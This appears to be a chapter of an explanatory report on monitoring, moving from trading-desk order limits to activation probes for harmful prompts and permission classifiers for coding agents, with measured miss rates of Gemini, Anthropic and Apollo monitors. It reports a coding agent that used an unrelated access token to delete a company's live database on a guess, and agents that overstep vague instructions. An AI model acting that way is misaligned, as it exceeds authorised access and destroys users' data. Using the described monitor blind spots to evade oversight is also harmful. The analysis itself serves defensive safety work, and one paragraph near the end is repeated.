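Citigroup's $2 billion limit on an order's value let 291 orders through. Citigroup had another hard block that cancelled any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but it was for orders that bypassed the firm's algorithms. The FCA found that the same block would have cancelled every order in the erroneous basket. Comparing an order with the stock's usual trading matters because a $500 million order may be reasonable for a very large company but absurd for a small one.

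A running total that could block orders could have limited both failures. At Knight, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. At Citigroup, a $4 billion limit checked as each order was added would have let through three orders, worth $3.8 billion in total, and blocked the fourth, assuming orders of average size. A limit on the basket would have blocked every order, because it checks the total before releasing any of them. A $4 billion limit on completed sales would not have been reached before the trader cancelled, because Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion by then.

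The trader entered the basket as one action, but the software treated it as 349 orders. The designer of an AI agent similarly has to choose whether to check individual deletions or the whole command when one command can delete thousands of records. Each deletion may look normal on its own, but checking the command makes it possible to compare the total with a limit. Such a limit is harder to set when an agent's separate steps look acceptable and have no common quantity to add up.

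### Why a total is not an average

Harmless orders dilute an average but not a running total. The total also rises when every order is small but there are abnormally many of them. In the SEC's example of a faulty algorithm, the total reaches $720 million after two minutes while the average order is still worth $6,000, so a monitor that used only the average would never raise an alarm.

This advantage disappears if the total always covers the same number of orders. The sum of the last 200 orders is 200 times their mean, so the two rules raise identical alarms if the threshold for the sum is 200 times as high. A total over a fixed time, however, rises with every extra order the algorithm sends. At 1,000 orders a second, a one-minute total includes 60,000 orders.

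Monitoring the average order value could still have revealed Citigroup's error, because order values, unlike danger scores, have no upper limit. If a desk had traded 10,000 baskets of $58 million each, adding one of $444 billion would raise the average to about $102 million.

A running total can still hide harm if purchases and sales cancel out. Knight's unwanted purchases exceeded its short sales by only $350 million, about 5% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had to unwind. The limit on its unmatched account avoided this problem because it applied to the sum of the two. Harmless orders also count toward a running total. A broker can allow for this by basing the limit on how much money it can afford to lose, but an agent's danger scores have no natural scale like money on which to base a limit.

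## Language-model classifiers: the mean, the maximum and the short window

Developers of language models use classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. A classifier that averages over the whole prompt can miss a harmful request of a few sentences if the prompt also contains an entire code repository. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes which averaged over a whole prompt did worse on long prompts, where the dangerous part may be too small to stand out from the noise.

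### From token scores to one verdict

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one by thousands of numbers called activations. These reflect both the token and the text before it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to give a logit for that token. A higher logit means a higher probability of harm.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations they use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

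A million-token prompt gets a million scores, which the developer has to combine into one verdict. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, independently of the others, an alarm triggered by any such score would flag 63% of harmless prompts of that length. The table gives five ways of combining the scores. Here sₜ is the score of token t, T is the number of tokens and w is the width of a window.

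| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T |
| Maximum of an EMA | highest Eₜ, where Eₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of any w neighbouring scores |
| Attention | sum of e^(qₜ) × vₜ, divided by the sum of e^(qₜ) |
| MultiMax | highest v from head 1 + highest v from head 2 + … |

An attention probe gives each token a value v, which measures how harmful the token looks, and a number q, which determines its weight. The probe learns from examples how to calculate both. The weights add up to 1, and a few tokens can account for most of the total. A probe may have several such pairs of calculations, called heads, and it adds up their results. Google DeepMind's MultiMax drops the weights and takes each head's highest value anywhere in the text.

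An EMA with a weight of 0.5 smooths only about as much as a rolling mean of three tokens, so its maximum is close to the maximum of the single-token scores.

### Why the best rule depends on the text

In the 2025 work, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They trained the mean probe and the EMA probe the same way and changed only how they combined the scores afterwards. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the language model. The EMA probe did better than a classifier that used 2% as much, but worse than one that used 9%.

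Averaging did better in another study from the same year. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The mean and two weighted averages, including attention, performed best. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close only on a set of conversations between doctors and patients.

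McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the averages did well because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a maximum depends on the most alarming words. Their texts were also at most about 4,000 tokens long, so there was less harmless material to dilute a signal. Anthropic's probes, by contrast, had to find harmful content that might take up only a small part of a long prompt.

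Even the attention probe sometimes relied too much on one word. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also give a high-stakes request a lower score when an ordinary request came with it.

An attention probe can, in principle, prevent dilution by giving harmful tokens more weight, but it first has to learn which tokens matter. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that an attention probe did consistently worse than a plain mean, and in one set of tests the gap was largest on long replies. This is probably because harmful evidence was rare in the training data, so the probe had little to learn its weights from.

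### Million-token prompts to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on much longer texts. Their probes had to detect when users asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, because training on long prompts takes a lot of computation.

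The long test prompts were short requests with whole code repositories added. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the longest had 1,040,000, which is Gemini's limit. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

Kramár and colleagues also set an alarm threshold for each probe, choosing the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of prompts. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The prompts in that set were all short, so a threshold could be badly wrong for long prompts.

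| Rule | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Maximum of an EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
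| Ten-token rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack. A 100-token request makes up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.011% of a 900,000-token one. If the request raised the logit of each of its tokens by 10, the mean over the long prompt would rise by about 0.001.

The EMA and MultiMax probes caught nearly all the long attacks but raised far more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. The highest of a million noisy scores is usually higher than the highest of a thousand, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged four in five harmless long prompts. A version with 10 heads flagged 7.76% of them and missed 0.4% of the attacks.

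The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. A stray high score has less effect because the other tokens in its window usually have low scores. A harmful request fills whole windows, so the code around it can't dilute their averages. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones.

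In Kramár and colleagues' results, ordinary attention probes raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 87.88% of attacks, although the researchers write that these probes trigger too often on such prompts. Long prompts can also dilute attention weights. Suppose each harmful token has a score of q = 5 and each harmless token has q = 0, so a harmful token gets 148 times as much weight. A harmful 100-token request then gets 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

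Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory and the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. The ten-token probe came close to the same miss rate after training only on short prompts.

### How much of the difference comes from the rule

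Besides having a different window, the ten-token probe passes the activations through a small neural network and has ten attention heads, while the mean and EMA probes are linear. Comparing the mean with the EMA is fairer because both start from a linear probe trained in the same way. Switching from the mean to the maximum of an EMA cut misses on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% and raised false alarms on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

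With ten-token windows, a 20-head version of the rolling probe missed 5.19% of the long attacks and flagged 1.0% of the harmless long prompts. When it instead used the highest single-token score for each head, it missed none of the attacks but flagged 6.53% of the harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens therefore prevented most of the false alarms but made the probe miss some attacks.

A higher threshold would also reduce the EMA's false alarms. Kramár and colleagues at first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to higher thresholds, and later raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With a weight of 1, the EMA probe flagged 4.19% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks. With a weight of 5, the ten-token probe did better than this on both measures, so the threshold alone doesn't explain its advantage.

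Small differences between the best probes mean little. The miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are all consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If that was its size, the ten-token probe missed seven attacks and the EMA probe missed four. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation prompts. After accounting for the luck in this selection, the ten-token probe was significantly better overall than the mean, EMA, attention and MultiMax probes, but not significantly better than the best of the other new designs. An automated search through about 2,500 programs produced one of those designs, which also takes maxima over tokens.

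The ten-token probe did less well on conversations that become malicious over several turns, missing 26.25% of them. The EMA probe missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11.48% for the ten-token probe. The ten-token probe missed 2.41% of a set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, but 42.46% of a set that the researchers generated with an AI model. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

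### Smoothing over sixteen tokens

Anthropic also settled on a short average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that monitors a whole exchange, including the model's reply as the model writes it. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, they replaced the window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which needs less memory. The monitor can act as soon as the EMA crosses the threshold, so the exchange's score is in effect the maximum of the EMA.

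The training labels covered whole exchanges, so if a reply started harmlessly and then turned harmful, its harmless beginning was also labelled "harmful". Training on every token equally would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is its smoothed logit, so that the positions the probe scored as most likely to be harmful counted most. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

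They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor the special weighting. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and using both lowered it most, to about 1.4%. Performance improved as the training window grew to about 16 tokens, then got worse with much longer windows.

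Training the probe directly on the highest score so far gave worse results. Only the highest-scoring token then affects what the probe learns, which can make training difficult. The maximum can still be a good rule for raising alarms.

A window of 10 or 16 tokens is much shorter than most harmful requests or answers. According to control-chart theory, a window as long as the event would detect it best, but the length varies between requests and is unknown in advance. A short window only has to be long enough to suppress stray high scores and short enough to fit inside the harmful passage.

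Even 16-token averages can cause false alarms when harmless conversations use many technical terms from biology or chemistry. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* addresses this by training on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and penalising uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two changes together increased the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. Averaging eight windows protects less against a single extreme token than it may seem to, because neighbouring windows overlap. Eight consecutive 16-token windows share nine tokens, and one very high score among those nine raises the average of every window.

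### Sending suspicious cases to a larger model

A probe that must almost never interrupt harmless users will miss many harmful conversations. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and their best language-model classifier caught 55%. The probe caught far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which they consider acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check.

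A cascade uses this idea. A cheap probe screens everything and passes some cases to a larger, more accurate model. In the 2025 work, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the larger model

where f is the share of harmless inputs that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the larger model and passes on 5% of inputs, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the larger model on everything. They found that a cascade with an EMA probe could cut costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

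*Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses a cascade. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone. A month-long test ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, or less than 1% of the escalated exchanges.

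Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

Other cascades use different rules to choose which cases to pass on. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of prompts. This gave a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues send the larger model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average the two scores. With one fine-tuned classifier, checking 40% of conversations this way worked as well as checking all of them.

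In all three designs, the larger model never examines an attack that gets a very low score from the probe, so even a better second stage can't correct dilution in the first. If a cascade used the Gemini probes' thresholds to decide which long prompts to escalate, a mean probe would escalate fewer than 1% of attacks. An EMA probe would escalate more than 98% of them, along with 13.55% of harmless prompts. That is far too many harmless prompts to refuse, but escalating them would still save most of the compute needed to run the larger model on every prompt. A first stage can therefore use less smoothing than a monitor that blocks prompts by itself. The 20-head MultiMax probe would save little, since it would escalate 82% of harmless prompts.

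### When the harm is a single step

These results show that a short window works well for harmful requests and answers, which usually span many tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, and every long attack in their test contained a complete harmful request. Their results don't show how a ten-token window would perform when an agent takes one catastrophic action.

Windows of tokens also differ from windows of actions. If a monitor gives each action one score, a ten-action window would miss the deleted database in the earlier example, where only a window of three actions or fewer could raise the alarm. A monitor that scores tokens is more likely to catch the deletion, because even a short command may contain ten tokens. But the name of the real database may differ from that of a test database by a single token, which has a weight of one tenth in a plain ten-token mean. Attention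 within the window can give that token more weight, and later tokens may also get higher scores because their activations reflect the name, but both depend on what the probe has learned.

A probe can also take account of earlier text without averaging its scores. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token. Each token's score depends on this memory, but the researchers don't smooth them afterwards. They divide sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and use the highest token score in each chunk. OpenAI's token-level classifiers instead combine attention with a gradual decay.

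Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, some as long as 1.02 million tokens. Taking the maximum of unsmoothed scores therefore doesn't have to cause as many false alarms as 20-head MultiMax did. However, this probe had far more training data, with more than a million labelled chunks from sessions of up to 221,000 tokens. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions but caught only 65.0% of harmful chunks.

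A probe trained on labels for individual chunks was better at finding the harmful part of a session than a matching probe trained on labels for whole sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, and the session-trained probe scored 0.641. The session-trained probe was slightly better at identifying which sessions contained any harm, with 0.958 compared with 0.947. A monitor can therefore be good at recognising dangerous sessions but poor at identifying which action to stop.

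In one simulated session, a user asked an agent to overwrite a company's billing records beyond recovery and presented this as routine work. The probe flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and its command, but a language model that read the same text flagged none of them. This example is closer to the case of the deleted database than a long harmful prompt is, but the user openly asked for the destruction. If an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake, there may be no suspicious request or reasoning beforehand.

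Smoothing also delays the alarm, although the delay is short when measured in tokens. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares a detector that raises an alarm at the first token above its threshold with one that waits for two unsafe tokens in a row. When each was allowed to flag 5% of harmless replies, the median delay after the harmful content began was 5 tokens for the first and 7 for the second. At 1%, the delays were 8.3 and 17 tokens. The rules may explain only part of this difference, because the detectors were also trained differently. A version of the faster detector trained without data marking where the harm began had a median delay of 25 tokens.

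A delay of a few tokens matters little if the system can hold back a command until the probe has scored all of it. In speed tests, Alfano and colleagues released each token only after its score had arrived. With 64 users and the probe sharing a processor with the language model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. But fast scoring helps only if the score is high enough to raise an alarm in time. In 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came after the first harmful chunk, and in another 168 the probe never raised one.

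## Coding agents: checking each action before it runs

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway one request. The volume held the live database and its backups.

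The agent's instructions warned against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but nothing enforced the warning. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday its clients had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane confirmed on Monday that Railway had recovered the data. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo either kind. With that window, someone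 responding to an alarm several hours late could still have restored the database.

Without the window, only a blocking check could have prevented the deletion. But the request identified the volume by a code, so its text didn't show that the database was live. A checker would have needed some other reason to block it, such as the fact that nobody had asked for a deletion.

### How auto mode decides

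Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with an automatic check, which works in this order:

1. The user's own prohibitions come first. A rule that forbids an action, or requires a prompt for it, applies before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.
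2. Auto mode allows tools that can only read or search, along with narrow actions that the user has approved in advance. It suspends broader rules that would let any code run.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review them.
4. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. A language model answers with a single token, block or allow, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
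5. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it gives a final verdict.

The model checks each action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the whole line counts as one action, so the model judges their combined effect.

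Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action, and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the classifier. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching agents that had gone beyond their instructions. Removing the user's messages instead gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

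When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the run.

By the time auto mode counts three denials in a row, it has already blocked all three actions, unlike a monitor that only counts harmful actions. The count decides only whether the agent may continue without a person. The limit of 20 covers denials that are spread over a long session and never come three in a row.

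### Fewer false blocks, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic measured the fast filter alone and both stages together. The false-alarm figures come from Anthropic employees' real tool calls. The first column of misses covers real cases in which an agent tried to take a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised, and the second covers artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real cases | Misses, 1,000 artificial cases |
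|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the filter had flagged, along with five or six of the 52 dangerous actions.

The published miss rate of 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases. Its standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/52), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 9% to 30%. The 10,000 harmless calls give a much narrower range for the false-alarm rate, about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to estimate the miss rate to within 5 percentage points. It can collect a case only when an agent tries something dangerous in a real session and somebody records it.

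The sample may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic drew it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

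### What a false block costs

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to every check. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls that need checking, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996^200 = 55%

With the fast filter alone, the same session would have 17 false blocks on average, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of 20.

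Real errors probably cluster, because some users' work involves far more unusual commands than others'. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial, whether correct or mistaken. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.4% of checks, mistaken denials alone would affect about 10% of sessions with only 26 checks each.

Anthropic writes that a false block usually leads to one retry, in which the agent reconsiders and finds another way. If every false block ended the session instead, more than half of these 200-check sessions would fail. The agent does the extra work here, whereas a false hospital alarm takes up a nurse's attention and a wrongly declined payment inconveniences a customer. The user has to step in only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If false blocks were independent and occurred in 0.4% of checks, about one in 80,000 harmless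 200-check sessions would have three in a row. The real rate is probably higher, because a retry may resemble the action that the classifier has just blocked.

Retries also give the classifier more chances to miss something. If it had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, independently of the others, it would miss at least one of three dangerous attempts 43% of the time. The benefit of retries therefore depends on the agent changing course after a denial, and the limit on denials matters most when it doesn't.

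### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves each action carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that few people approve actions this carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the study changed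 only the text on the screen.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, and most testers behaved much like the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

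Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 137 commands that failed both checks and 110 that passed both. A second reviewer who hardly reads the prompts adds little. If testers and auto mode could each have vetoed any command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, in the article that announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers. The study's design may also have favoured the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier tends to recognise danger but misjudge permission. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would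 have scored 100%. The 89% therefore has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate from March.

Data from real use gives the result some support. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

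In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But with all permission checks switched off, attacks on these models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves provided nearly all of this protection. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation.

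Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. Terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs, restart services or clear old files. Each request had a clear aim but could leave open which objects it covered, how many, or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

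Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the overall counts. These counts, together with the percentages that Ji and colleagues report, show where the misses came from.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Auto mode allowed it without a check | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

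Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, so a more accurate classifier would not have caught them. Among the actions it did check, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these requests it did no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues don't think their stress test result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests covered different kinds of work. Anthropic's cases came from everyday use, and someone had thought each one looked wrong. The stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the user's request vague.

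In a second study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much that vagueness mattered. They gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. But 132 of these 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without specifying whose files. The answer key allowed only the user's own, so deleting a colleague's counted as unauthorised.

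The researchers then stated these limits in a sentence added to each request and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again without running them.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

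Both kinds of error fell for all three products, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of its runs, up from 25%.

Stating the limits worked better than using a stronger model or giving the checker more information. A stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. In a test given to nine models, adding the output of earlier commands made no overall difference to misses when the limits were not stated. Stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the output then cut them to 2%. A command to cancel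 a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker needs the earlier output to find out who owns the job. Similarly, a checker at PocketOS would have needed to know which database the volume held.

The 81% is therefore a fair measure of how poorly auto mode enforced limits that users hadn't spelled out. It is much weaker evidence of whether auto mode would stop an obviously catastrophic command. Anthropic's 17% is closer to everyday use, but it is based on nine misses among dangers that somebody had noticed. Yang and colleagues also took their added sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. Limits written by real users may be incomplete or wrong.

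Vague requests create danger even before a checker reviews any action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested three coding agents on maintenance tasks with underspecified instructions, and the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Like the PocketOS agent, they tended to guess instead of stopping.

tested three coding agents on maintenance tasks with underspecified instructions, and the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They tended to guess instead of stopping, as the PocketOS agent did.

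Repeated checks of the same actions also gave different answers. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions the first time, and 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them with the original requests. A designer could reduce this noise by checking each action several times and averaging the scores. Safe actions wouldn't mask a dangerous one, because each average would cover only one action, but the extra checks would cost more and might make the agent wait longer.

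Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. The checker therefore rated many of the remaining misses as far from catastrophic, although those ratings could be wrong.

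### Watcher's scale of severity

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, sells a monitor that grades the severity of each action. The company's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three stages that resemble auto mode's. Fixed rules approve or deny about 55% of actions. A cheap language model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a more capable model, which makes the final decision. The monitor blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions, so the chance of any block in a session of 200 independent actions is at most 18%.

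Both models score severity from 1 to 10. Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. The score depends on what the user authorised, who the action would affect and whether anyone could undo the damage.

| Severity | Example | When Watcher blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Installing a well-known package that the task needs | Never |
| 4–6 | Deleting files outside the task that have no stored earlier version | Under strict settings |
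| 7–8 | Overwriting history on a branch that colleagues use | Under permissive settings too |
| 9–10 | Destroying production data beyond recovery | Always |

The default threshold is 6. Watcher's scale distinguishes a mistyped path from a deleted database, which *AGENTCAP*'s trust score does not, but only if the model has information about what the command will affect. Apollo therefore lets organisations list which systems are live and which are for testing.

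In Apollo's tests, the default version caught 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10, including all of those at 9 and 10, and blocked none at 1 to 3. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version caught 88.4%, blocked fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and added 1–3% to the cost but 8–12% to the time.

Apollo, like Anthropic, was testing its own product. It inserted failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions, producing a dataset of 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. Language models assigned most of the severity labels, and Apollo checked them against more than 100 labels from a researcher. Apollo also chose its models and thresholds based on its own evaluations, so Watcher may do somewhat worse on new cases. The headline figures leave out actions with a severity of 4 to 7, where a monitor is most likely to confuse an overreach with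 a legitimate request. The stress test of auto mode consisted largely of such ambiguous cases, so its 81% miss rate isn't comparable to Watcher's 7.1%.

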